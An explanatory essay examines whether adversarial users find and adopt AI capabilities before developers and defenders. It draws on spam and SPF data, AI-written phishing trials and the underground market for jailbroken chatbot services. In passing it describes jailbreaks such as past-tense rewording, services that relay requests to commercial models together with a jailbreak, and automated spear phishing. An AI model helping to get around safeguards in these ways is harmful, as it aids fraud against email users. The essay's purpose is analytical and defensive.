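# Whether and why adversarial users discover AI capabilities before developers and defenders

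## What does it mean to discover a capability first?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, hold conversations and make images on request. Some users are adversarial, meaning that they break the provider's rules or set out to harm others. They range from lone spammers to state hacking groups. Defenders are the people whose job is to prevent or repair the harm, such as security teams, email providers and the maintainers of widely used software. People in computer security often say that adversarial users learn what a new model can do before its developer does, and use those abilities before defenders can.

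The idea is older than AI. The security writer Bruce Schneier illustrated it with the motorcar in *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (2012). At the end of the horse-and-buggy era, a bank robber could just drive off in a car, while the police department had to decide it needed one, get the budget, choose a model, buy it, write policies and train its officers. Schneier allowed for exceptions such as fingerprinting, which helped only the police, and radio, which helped both sides but the police more.

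In the motorcar story, the robber and the police chief both already know that cars are fast, so neither discovers anything, and the robber just gets a car sooner. With AI models, there is often also something to discover, because the company that makes a model doesn't start with a list of what the model can do.

### Why developers have to search for a model's abilities

Programmers write the instructions an ordinary program follows, but a modern AI model learns from examples, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains. Developers feed a network of simple connected units an enormous number of these examples, often with no goal beyond predicting the next word. When the network gets one wrong, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers that set the strength of its connections. The finished model contains billions or trillions of these numbers. No person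 chose them, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, so developers find out what a model can do mainly by trying it.

No tester can type every possible request. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives a harmless example. Some time after the release of one model that handled images and text, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to the request markedly improved the pictures (Unreal Engine is a tool for making video games). Experience with a smaller model may also fail to reveal what a larger one can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) showed with three examples that specific abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, and *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that no known test could rule out such surprises. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues still held that testing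 before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail.

Sometimes the developer discovers a capability first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic discovered the improvement by running a test it already had.

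### The terms

A *capability* is anything a model can do under some set of inputs, tools and further training that a person could arrange. Examples include writing a polite complaint and writing a program that steals passwords. Some researchers use a stricter definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average score, over a range of questions and phrasings, stays well above a baseline and survives small rewordings. It separates latent abilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. An average is useful for comparing models, but it can hide abilities that matter for misuse. If a model fails at a task under 49 phrasings out of 50 and always succeeds under the last, its average is 2 per cent. A tester might dismiss the ability, but a fraudster who knows the right phrasing can use it every time. An assessment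 of misuse therefore has to count latent abilities, as well as abilities that a user can add with cheap retraining.

*Discovery* happens the first time somebody gets a system to show a capability and recognises it. *Elicitation* is the work that leads to discovery, such as rewording the request, giving the model tools like a web browser, letting it try a hundred times, or training it further. The techniques that *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists include adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, which takes almost no effort. When determined users later get more out of a model than its tests did, researchers call the difference an elicitation gap.

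A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from helping with misuse. The developer may train the model to refuse questions about nerve gas, a filter may block the answer, or the provider may monitor accounts and close suspicious ones. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough. Someone who finds a jailbreak has found a way around the safeguards but has not necessarily discovered a capability, since the developer often knew about the capability already and built the safeguard for that reason.

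An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek-R1, is one whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download, run and retrain. Its developer cannot see what people do with their copies, so a discovery made using a copy may go unrecorded.

In software security, a *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers know of or exploit before a fix exists. For example, a spy agency might use a bug in a phone's messaging app for a year before the phone's maker hears of it. Carlini and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any previously unknown flaw, including those their own model found. *Disclosure* means telling the people who can repair a flaw, and later the public. Anthropic, for example, reports a flaw privately and publishes the details within 135 days.

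### Three races and three rivals

The popular claim that adversarial users come first is vague about who they are ahead of and what they do first. They could be first to discover a capability, to adopt it, or to use it at large scale. *Adoption* is regular use of a capability by a group, measured as a share of the group's members or of its output. Large-scale use means the capability reaches enough targets to change how much harm people suffer.

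Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) distinguish innovation, adoption and disruption in much the same way in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of AI on underground cybercrime forums. They borrow from earlier work a six-stage account of how a criminal use of technology grows. The right conditions must exist, and somebody must overcome barriers to entry, such as skill. Criminals then compete to find a way to grow beyond the experiment, but bottlenecks or defenders can stop them. Finally, the market fills up as too many criminals compete for the same resources. Many experiments fail before they reach any scale, so the study treats jailbreaks in well-funded laboratories as a poor guide to what criminals actually do.

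In *The Quick vs. the Strong*, Schneier (2017) described a contest between "the quick", people with little power who adopt new technology sooner, and "the strong", who start later but get more out of it. If that is right, criminals could adopt a technology first and governments and large companies could still get more out of it in the end.

An adversarial user who discovers a capability before the developer has shown that the developer's testing missed something. One who discovers it before the defenders may do harm before any protection exists. People tend to leave out the comparison with ordinary legitimate users, who serve as a control group. If novelists and accountants find the same trick in the same week as fraudsters, then the fraudsters found it because many people were trying things, and bad intent had little to do with it. It also matters which adversarial users one means. According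 to Hughes and colleagues, new classes of software attack rarely if ever come from the criminal underground. They come mostly from academics, security companies and government security services, and government hackers can be adversarial users too.

An invented case shows how different groups can be first to discover a capability, adopt it widely and use it on a large scale. A company releases a language model in January. Its testers never thought to paste in a dozen of someone's old emails and ask for another. In the first week a fraudster does, and sees that the imitation would fool the victim's colleagues. The fraudster is the first to discover the capability, and tells no one. In March the support staff of a software firm discover the same trick. By June, 40% of such firms use it daily to draft replies, compared with 5% of fraud gangs, because most gangs are content with the templates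 they already have. Ordinary users are therefore ahead in adoption. In July an email provider learns of the trick from a victim's complaint and generates a million imitations to train its filter. By then the fraudster has sent 400 messages and collected two payments, having never found enough people willing to receive stolen money, so the defender is the first to use the capability on a large scale. A report on this case could truthfully say that criminals found the capability first or that they lagged behind businesses.

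### A capability unknown, or a use misjudged

A developer can also fall behind when it knows what its model can do but misjudges how people will misuse it. In June 2020 OpenAI began to give outside programmers access to GPT-3, an early large language model. It had prepared for people to generate misleading political content and, with its coding model Codex, malicious software. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company went on to stop hundreds of actors who wanted to use its models for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and other kinds were more common than it had expected.

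That is a different failure from not knowing what the model could do. OpenAI presumably knew that GPT-3 could write an advertisement before spammers used it for that, but misjudged who would want one. It also misjudged the form misuse would take. Earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to think that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk.

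The two failures need different remedies. Better elicitation before release can uncover an unknown capability, but it will not show how many spammers there are or which tasks they would want to automate. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes a developer's admission that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The developer was referring to how people will use and abuse the technology, which is harder to test for than a capability.

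Some notorious cases involve neither failure. In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, produced sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues point out that the image generator's promoters had explicitly advertised sexualised content with very few restrictions. The users therefore did not discover a capability that the developer had missed.

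### What would count as evidence

To show who discovered a capability first, we need to know when an adversarial user first had it and when the developer first recorded it. If a test report from before release describes the capability, it refutes the claim that adversarial users were first in that case. An attack that relies on a capability missing from every such report supports the claim only weakly, because companies do not publish everything they find. To compare adoption, we need shares over the same period, such as the proportions of spam and business email that AI writes. A count of incidents does not provide these shares. Evidence of large-scale use would include figures for victims, money or volume, compared with what the same criminals achieved without AI.

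A single incident rarely shows who discovered a capability first or how widely it has been adopted. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker the company had seen with a zero-day exploit (a working attack on an unfixed flaw) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. The capability was therefore used, but not on a large scale as far as is known, and one attacker is not evidence that a group had adopted it. Carlini and colleagues had described the same sort of ability a month earlier, so a developer was first by the public dates, although the attacker may have been at work long before Google noticed.

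The public record is also biased, in more than one direction. It makes attackers look slower and fewer than they are, partly because successful attackers hide. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Google had earlier put the 2024 figure at 75, according to VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*, and such totals change as older incidents come to light. Google could directly attribute only 42 of the 90 to anyone, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. A fraudster with a good prompt probably leaves even less evidence. Bengio and colleagues also report that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud because they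 are embarrassed or fear further harm.

Defenders' secrecy has the opposite effect. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so the team could describe almost none of them. It published hashes so that it could later prove what it already had. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing about a document but lets anyone check the document against it once the document is public. Without such a record, a defender who finds a flaw in April and publishes in August will look slower than an attacker whose attack comes to light in June.

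Financial incentives also distort the record. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. That September the blogger Matthew Rosenquist (2025) pointed readers to the paper and wrote that criminals' rapid adoption of AI had "outpaced predictions". Security researchers found no proof in the paper. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, dismissed its findings as almost complete nonsense, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. By November MIT Sloan had taken the paper down and, according to Techzine, announced a revised version. Ransomware gangs may still use AI, but the best-known figure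 for their adoption of it was worthless. Hughes and colleagues think security companies have a clear incentive to present small experiments in their reports as a major phenomenon. AI developers have a similar incentive, since alarm about a model also advertises its power, and Carlini and colleagues work for the company that makes the model they tested.

Observers can also mistake a researcher for a criminal. A team at New York University's engineering school built a prototype of AI-powered ransomware called Ransomware 3.0. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, security analysts took it for real malware and raised an alarm across the industry, although the program would not work outside a laboratory.

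## Do spammers and phishers adopt new tools before legitimate senders?

Email is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured how fast both adversarial and legitimate users adopt a new tool. Companies that filter mail see millions of messages from spammers and from everyone else, so they can work out what share of each group's mail uses the tool. Spam is unsolicited bulk mail. Phishing is mail that impersonates somebody the recipient trusts in order to get a password, a payment or a click. An early claim that spammers adopt new tools first dates from 2004 and concerned a tool that their opponents had invented.

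### A list of permitted servers

The sender of an email can write almost any return address on it, so a fraudster can send a message that appears to come from a bank. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a standard that was new in 2004, makes this forgery harder. Mori, Takahashi and colleagues explained how it works in *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* (2011). The owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a record in the internet's public directory of names, listing the numerical addresses of the servers that may send mail for that domain. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the record for the domain in the sender's address and checks whether the message came from a listed server. The record for ietf.org, for example, listed six blocks of addresses and ended with "-all", which means that receivers should reject mail from anywhere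 else. Owners who are less sure of their lists can choose a milder ending, which means that receivers should only treat such mail as suspicious.

A pass therefore shows that a message comes from the domain it names, but not that the domain's owner is honest. In TechNewsWorld's *Survey Finds Spammers Embracing Sender Authentication*, Scott Chasin of the email security company MX Logic pointed out that anybody could buy a throwaway domain for $5 and publish a record for it. Steve Linford, founder of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, added that the record could list every address on the internet as the spammer's own, so mail from any hijacked computer would pass.

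CipherTrust, an Atlanta company that sold mail filters, looked for spammers using SPF in about two million messages that its customers received between May and July 2004, according to LinuxSecurity's (2004) summary of a report by the journalist Paul Roberts. Only about 5 per cent of the messages came from domains with a valid SPF record. CipherTrust's announcement, *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), reported that 34 per cent more spam than legitimate mail was passing the check, and that a spam message was three times as likely to pass as to fail. Dmitri Alperovitch, a CipherTrust engineer, told TechNewsWorld that spammers were adopting SPF "at a greater rate than legitimate senders".

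Reporters misreported the numbers almost at once. TechNewsWorld wrote that spam was three times more likely to pass than legitimate mail, a much stronger claim. Callaghan (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, changed the 34 per cent to 38 and also reported a separate figure from MX Logic, that 10 per cent of all spam came with SPF records.

*Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts* (Bortzmeyer, 2004), a post to the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG, replied to Callaghan's article and called the CipherTrust story very weak. The story referred to records for Sender ID, a related standard backed by Microsoft, but Bortzmeyer objected that no such records existed yet because the standard was unfinished. Bortzmeyer also found SPF records in a personal collection of spam, but very few, and argued that spammers had no incentive to publish them immediately because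 few sites would check. One person's spam is a small sample, but CipherTrust's conclusion has a more serious arithmetical problem.

### Correcting for the amount of spam

In 2004 spammers sent far more mail than everyone else combined. Even if they had adopted SPF more slowly than legitimate senders, they could still have sent most of the mail that passed SPF checks. To find out which group adopted SPF faster, we need to compare the share of spam that passed with the share of legitimate mail that passed, and we can't calculate those shares without knowing how much of all mail was spam.

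Several filtering companies estimated the share of email that was spam in 2004. Postini's monthly figures ranged from 75 to 78 per cent between May and August, according to ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2004). Symantec (2004) put spam at 64 per cent of mail in May and 65 per cent in June, and ClickZ reported that Symantec's figure was still 65 per cent in July. MessageLabs found 63.5 per cent for the first half of the year (Out-Law, 2004), but 94.5 per cent for July and 84.2 per cent for August (Pinsent Masons, 2004). The companies had different customers and definitions, so the true figure is uncertain, but about 70 per cent is a reasonable middle estimate.

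In a hypothetical sample of 700 spam and 300 legitimate messages, CipherTrust's 5 per cent would mean that 50 pass the check. If 34 per cent more spam than legitimate mail passes, about 29 of those 50 are spam and 21 are legitimate. Legitimate mail is then ahead, with 7 per cent of it passing (21 of 300), compared with 4 per cent of spam (29 of 700). The same calculation for the published estimates gives the following.

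| Estimate of spam's share of mail | Spam that passed | Legitimate mail that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 63.5% (MessageLabs, January to June) | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| 65% (Symantec, July) | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| 76% (Postini, August) | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 84.2% (MessageLabs, August) | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| 94.5% (MessageLabs, July) | 3.0% | 38.9% |

The last row is hard to believe, since it would mean that nearly two fifths of legitimate mail already passed in the summer of 2004. But in every row, legitimate mail passed at a higher rate than spam. If *s* is spam's share of all mail, the pass rate for spam divided by the pass rate for legitimate mail is 1.34 × (1 − *s*) / *s*. This ratio equals 1 when *s* is about 57 per cent, so spammers were ahead only if spam made up less than that share of the mail CipherTrust examined. That is possible, because the company's announcement didn't give the spam share of its sample,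 but every estimate above is higher than 57 per cent.

All of this assumes that CipherTrust was counting messages. If the 34 per cent had been a difference between the rates at which spam and legitimate mail passed, Alperovitch would have been right. The announcement's wording ("34 percent more spam is passing") suggests a count. CipherTrust's chief technology officer, Paul Judge, also told Roberts that slightly more of the authenticated 5 per cent was spam than legitimate mail. If spam had been 34 per cent more likely to pass, then with 70 per cent of mail being spam, that 5 per cent would have contained about three times as much spam as legitimate mail, which doesn't fit Judge's description.

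MX Logic's figure of 10 per cent cannot show whether spammers adopted SPF before legitimate senders, because Callaghan gave no matching figure for legitimate mail. It also fits badly with CipherTrust's survey. If 70 per cent of mail was spam and a tenth of that spam had SPF records, spam with SPF records would make up 7 per cent of all mail, more than the 5 per cent CipherTrust found for spam and legitimate mail together.

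Spammers adopted email authentication early, but they don't seem to have adopted it before legitimate senders as a group. They were publishing SPF records when, according to TechNewsWorld, only 31 of the 1,000 largest American companies had deployed email authentication, up from 11 in May.

Seven years later, legitimate mail passed SPF checks far more often than spam did. Mori and colleagues compared a month of delivery logs from a company network with the SPF records of the sending domains. About 174,000 of 1.57 million spam messages (11 per cent) passed, compared with 1.07 million of 2.34 million legitimate messages (46 per cent). The rate for all spam was probably lower, because the network first turned away every message from an unfamiliar sender and waited for a second attempt. Most spam programs never make one, so a lot of cruder spam never reached the logs.

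The same study found that some spammers used the tool without understanding it, or at least without checking their settings. It found 980 domains whose records declared that no server was allowed to send mail for them, and 950 of these had sent spam. Mori and colleagues suspected that somebody had automated the domains' management and misconfigured it.

They nonetheless wrote that it was "well known" that spammers were among the early adopters of SPF, citing a 2004 news article by Paul Roberts, the journalist who had reported CipherTrust's survey. The survey's count had apparently become common knowledge, although nobody had corrected it for the volume of spam.

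### Mail written by AI

It is easy to check whether a message passes SPF, but AI-written text is harder to recognise. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt so far to identify it. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, examined hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had identified as malicious or unsolicited between February 2022 and April 2025.

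Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* estimates that by April 2025, AI had written at least 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The researchers assumed that people wrote practically all email before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they measured each detector's false-positive rate by how often it labelled older emails as AI-written. They also generated malicious emails with language models to test whether the detectors caught them. All three detection methods they tried showed AI use rising after ChatGPT's release, and the main estimates come from the most precise one.

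This calibration is the study's main strength, but the detectors learned what human spam looked like in 2022, and human spammers may have changed their style since. The sample also contains only mail that Barracuda caught, so it excludes any messages that AI helped slip past Barracuda's filters.

The AI share of spam may well have risen since the April 2025 estimate, which *MIT Technology Review* was still citing in February 2026, as Barracuda (2026) noted. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of research on AI for corporate security teams, repeats a much higher figure, that 82.6 per cent of phishing attacks "incorporated artificial intelligence" in the winter of 2024–25. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because phishing is a different category from spam and a fraudster might use AI for a fake website or a translation. But the survey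 gives no false-positive rate for its figure, so Hao and colleagues' estimates are safer to use.

The closest equivalent for legitimate writing is *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They estimated how much text AI had written or substantially modified in four kinds of document up to September 2024, and they too checked their method against text from before ChatGPT. In American consumers' complaints about financial companies, the estimated share rose from 1.5 per cent, the method's false-positive level, to 15.3 per cent in August 2023, and then only to 17.7 per cent a year later. The share reached 24 per cent in press releases on the distribution service Newswire, and almost 14 per cent in those of the United Nations. It was lowest in LinkedIn job adverts, at 3 to 4 per cent overall.

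By these measures, spammers used AI for about twice as large a share of their writing as the legitimate group that used it most. Business email compromise fraudsters used it for the same share as the United Nations and a smaller share than press officers. The AI share of spam had about seven more months to grow than that of press releases, but Newswire's share had already been flat for most of a year.

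Spam had the highest AI share in 2025, but spammers may not have moved first. The AI share of complaints reached 15.3 per cent within about nine months of ChatGPT's release. If the AI share of spam had risen in a straight line from zero at the release to 51 per cent in April 2025, it would have been about the same at nine months, roughly 16 per cent. Barracuda writes that spam pulled well ahead of other kinds of attack during the last year of the data, so a large part of the rise may have come late. If so, people complaining about their banks took up AI faster than spammers did, and spammers overtook them because spammers' use kept rising after the complainants' use had levelled off.

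The levelling off is itself uncertain, because Liang and colleagues warn that newer models may write text that is harder to detect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that growth on the web was still speeding up. It estimated that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. These estimates depend heavily on correcting for detector error, since an uncorrected detector gave a substantially higher figure for the years before commercial language models, when the true share was low. Spammers also publish web pages, so the web is not a pure sample of legitimate writing.

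The comparison between spam and legitimate writing is also imprecise for other reasons. The two teams used different detectors, and one counted emails while the other estimated a proportion of text. Press releases and pill advertisements are also different kinds of writing. A better test would run the same detector over legitimate marketing emails from the same months. Marketers, like spammers, email many strangers and want them to click, so any remaining difference would have more to do with intent.

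### Counting messages and counting senders

The claim being tested is about senders, but even a perfect detector would count messages. Suppose that only one of 100 spammers writes with AI, and that this spammer sends half of all spam. Half of all spam would then be AI-written, even though 1 per cent of spammers had adopted AI.

In Mori and colleagues' logs, 11 per cent of spam messages passed the SPF check, but hardly any of the computers that send spam did. The logs contained about 115,000 addresses from a blacklist of home computers and similar machines, the kind that spammers hijack, and only 94 of them (less than 0.1 per cent) sent any mail that passed. Of the 336 addresses from a list of known spam gangs, which tend to rent proper servers, 26 (8 per cent) sent mail that passed. A little over half of the addresses from a public list of trustworthy senders did.

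Counting addresses doesn't tell us the number of spammers either, since one spammer can control thousands of hijacked computers. Counting domains has a similar problem. Between 21 and 37 per cent of spamming domains had SPF records, depending on the list. The rate was 58 per cent for the world's 500 most prominent sites but only 21 per cent for domains belonging to free email services. Mori and colleagues explain that some of those services own many domains and don't bother to publish records for them. Nobody has the list of spammers needed to calculate their true adoption rate.

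Among legitimate senders, the share of text written by AI can understate adoption. Large firms post most of the job adverts on LinkedIn, and they are slow to use AI to write them. Liang and colleagues found that AI had written up to 10 per cent of the text in adverts from small firms, and 10 to 15 per cent for some types of job at small firms founded after 2015. The overall figure of 3 to 4 per cent therefore understates how many employers had started using AI. The 51 per cent figure for spam probably overstates adoption, so comparing the two probably exaggerates the gap between spammers and employers.

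### Does AI-written phishing work better?

If spammers adopted AI because it worked, trials should show that AI-written mail fools more people. The best-known trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), appears at first to show this. It tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to the recipient. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

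The first group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until mail programs stopped blocking it, and 12 per cent clicked on the link. The second received an email written by human experts that offered a research collaboration, and 54 per cent clicked. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email, and again 54 per cent clicked. In the last group, a human could improve the AI's work, and 56 per cent clicked. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same results and estimates that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

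With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54 per cent is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the AI may have been slightly better than the experts or a good deal worse. The participants had also volunteered their affiliation and field of work, which made them easier to look up. The AI's emails differed from the spam sent to the first group in both who wrote them and how closely they fitted the reader, so comparing those groups does not separate the two effects.

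Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested personalization and AI authorship separately in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They worked with a university that was running security training and sent test emails to about 7,700 of its email users. Each email was either generic or personalized, and either a human or an AI had written it.

| | Written by a human | Written by AI |
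|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 4.1% clicked | 3.7% clicked |
| Personalised email | 24.2% clicked | 10.0% clicked |

AI made no useful difference when the email was generic. Personalisation made a large difference, and humans did it much better than the AI, although they wrote only 100 emails. The AI was faster and cheaper, taking about 45 seconds and 3 cents per email, while the humans took about seven minutes.

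The people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles into something vague. When the models had only a few facts, they stuck to them. Specific detail also seemed to help in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), where participants who rated 35 AI-written phishing emails found the more personal ones less suspicious.

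AI can also help defenders, but trials have produced conflicting results on how well current filters work. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but this means little because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15 per cent chance of letting all 18 through. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the commercial filter at the university flagged one of 3,949 test emails.

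### Why bulk spam moved before targeted fraud

Spammers have thus adopted AI most widely for generic mail, where the largest trial found no gain in clicks. AI may still help them, because the researchers who wrote the human version of the generic email could write well and knew the university, while a spammer working in a second language starts from a lower level. Barracuda reports that the AI-written emails in its data were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the human ones, but were no more urgent in tone. Columbia Engineering quotes Hao as concluding that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies.

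Bulk mailers also need to get past the filter, which a click rate doesn't measure. A filter can easily block a message once the same wording has appeared a thousand times, but a language model can produce a thousand versions. Hao and colleagues found spam emails that looked like rewordings of one another. Barracuda compares this to the way marketers test several versions of an advertisement and keep the best. No human could do this by hand for a product that one recipient in many thousands buys. The spammer also loses almost nothing if some versions come out badly.

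In business email compromise, by contrast, the fraudster typically writes to one senior person, such as a chief financial officer, and asks for a wire transfer. Writing the email is a small part of the job, and saving seven minutes on it matters little when the payment could be large, but a clumsy sentence could waste the whole effort. If a careful human is still more than twice as likely as an AI to get the recipient to click, as in Czybik and colleagues' trial, the fraudster has good reason to keep writing without AI.

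The group slowest to adopt AI may therefore have the most to gain if the models improve. Czybik and colleagues cite Barracuda's estimate that spear phishing makes up only 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 per cent of data breaches. Their system ran on small models that anyone can download, and in an informal test ChatGPT compiled better target profiles. Asaf Cidon, one of Hao's co-authors, expects cheap voice cloning to make impersonation far more effective once attackers adopt it widely, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

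## How quickly have criminals and state hackers taken up generative AI?

Email filters can show only how spammers use AI. To learn how other criminals use it, researchers have bought illicit AI services, read criminals' conversations on online forums and investigated computer break-ins.

### The market in illicit AI

A fraudster can do a lot with an ordinary ChatGPT account, but the provider may refuse some requests and close the account. A market has grown up to help people get around this. Some sellers put a chat page in front of an open-weight model without safeguards. Others secretly pass their customers' requests to a commercial model together with a jailbreak, or sell the jailbreak alone. Sellers also offer ordinary access to commercial models through accounts they have stolen, shared out or registered in bulk.

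*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The title is short for "malicious LLM applications", where LLM means large language model. The researchers searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Of the 13,353 listings they collected, only 25 offered a malicious AI service, and those covered 14 different services. The first appeared on 12 April 2023, about four and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The number of listings then rose from two to twelve during July and August.

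The study's headline figure of 212 services also includes 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where people make and share chatbots. Lin and colleagues searched for these by keyword, kept those that an obscenity filter flagged, and counted a chatbot if it gave a usable answer to a malicious request at least once in three tries. Some of the makers may therefore have been interested in sexual conversation rather than crime.

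The researchers could identify the models behind the free chatbots and behind seven of the 14 services on sale. They found only eight models, six of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. As far as the researchers could tell, the sellers were mostly passing on other companies' technology. The rise of this market in 2023 is therefore evidence that sellers moved quickly to resell the models, but it is little evidence of who discovered what the models could do.

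Lin and colleagues bought nine of the 14 paid services or got them as free samples, and tested them with malicious requests from the sellers' advertisements. The table shows how often a request for malicious code produced a program that compiled, meaning it was at least valid code.

| Service | Advertised price in 2023 | Code that compiled | Working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | No |
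| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | No |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | No |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | Yes |

Buyers could not judge a service by its price, since one of the most expensive was the worst. The four best services were no longer available by March 2024. Three of them ran on old OpenAI models that the study classed as uncensored, and these services stopped working when OpenAI retired the models in January 2024.

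The researchers asked the services for programs to attack two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software, then ran the results against a real copy of it. Of the 50 programs the services produced, 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. Some of the services' programs did succeed against a training website that its makers had deliberately left vulnerable, so the services could produce textbook attacks but could not adapt them to a particular target.

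The services also wrote poor phishing emails. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78 per cent of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of those from before GPT-3.5. Participants also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing, but their suspicion applied to both kinds of phishing email. The services' emails mostly made urgent demands for account details, while the older ones more often invited the reader to get in touch or open an invoice.

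The study's best evidence about demand comes from WormGPT, the most notorious of these products, which cost €109 a month. Two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to its sellers received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Unless the sellers had other addresses or several customers shared a payment, WormGPT had at most 84 paying customers in its first two months, though Lin and colleagues call the revenue staggering. Some of those customers probably got nothing for their money. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them, and people on the forums complained of the same thing.

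Lin and colleagues also argue that the services are cheaper than ordinary malware, because the most expensive one cost $199 a month while a computer worm on one forum cost $399. But two months of that service would have cost almost as much as the worm.

### From criminal chatbots to stolen accounts

Hughes and colleagues, the Cambridge-led team that studied cybercrime forums, found that sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the big forums until late 2024, by which time interest had begun to fade. Discussions were mainly requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and complaints that the tools could not write working code without expert help. Even the apparent developers of one much-reported chatbot described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". (The team altered its quotations slightly to protect the posters.) Forum members increasingly jailbroke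 mainstream models themselves.

The November 2025 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* nevertheless reported that the market had matured that year. Sellers on English- and Russian-language forums offered tools with several functions, and almost every notable tool was advertised as helping with phishing. Sellers had also copied the pricing of legitimate software, offering a free version with advertisements and paid tiers with extra features such as image generation. This is compatible with the Cambridge findings, because Google described what sellers advertised, while Hughes and colleagues looked for satisfied customers and found hardly any.

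In one of these advertisements, the sellers of a toolkit called Xanthorox described it as a custom-built AI that ran on its own servers and could write malware. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Google then closed the accounts involved. More than two years after the first listings that Lin and colleagues found, its sellers still depended on models that other companies could block them from using.

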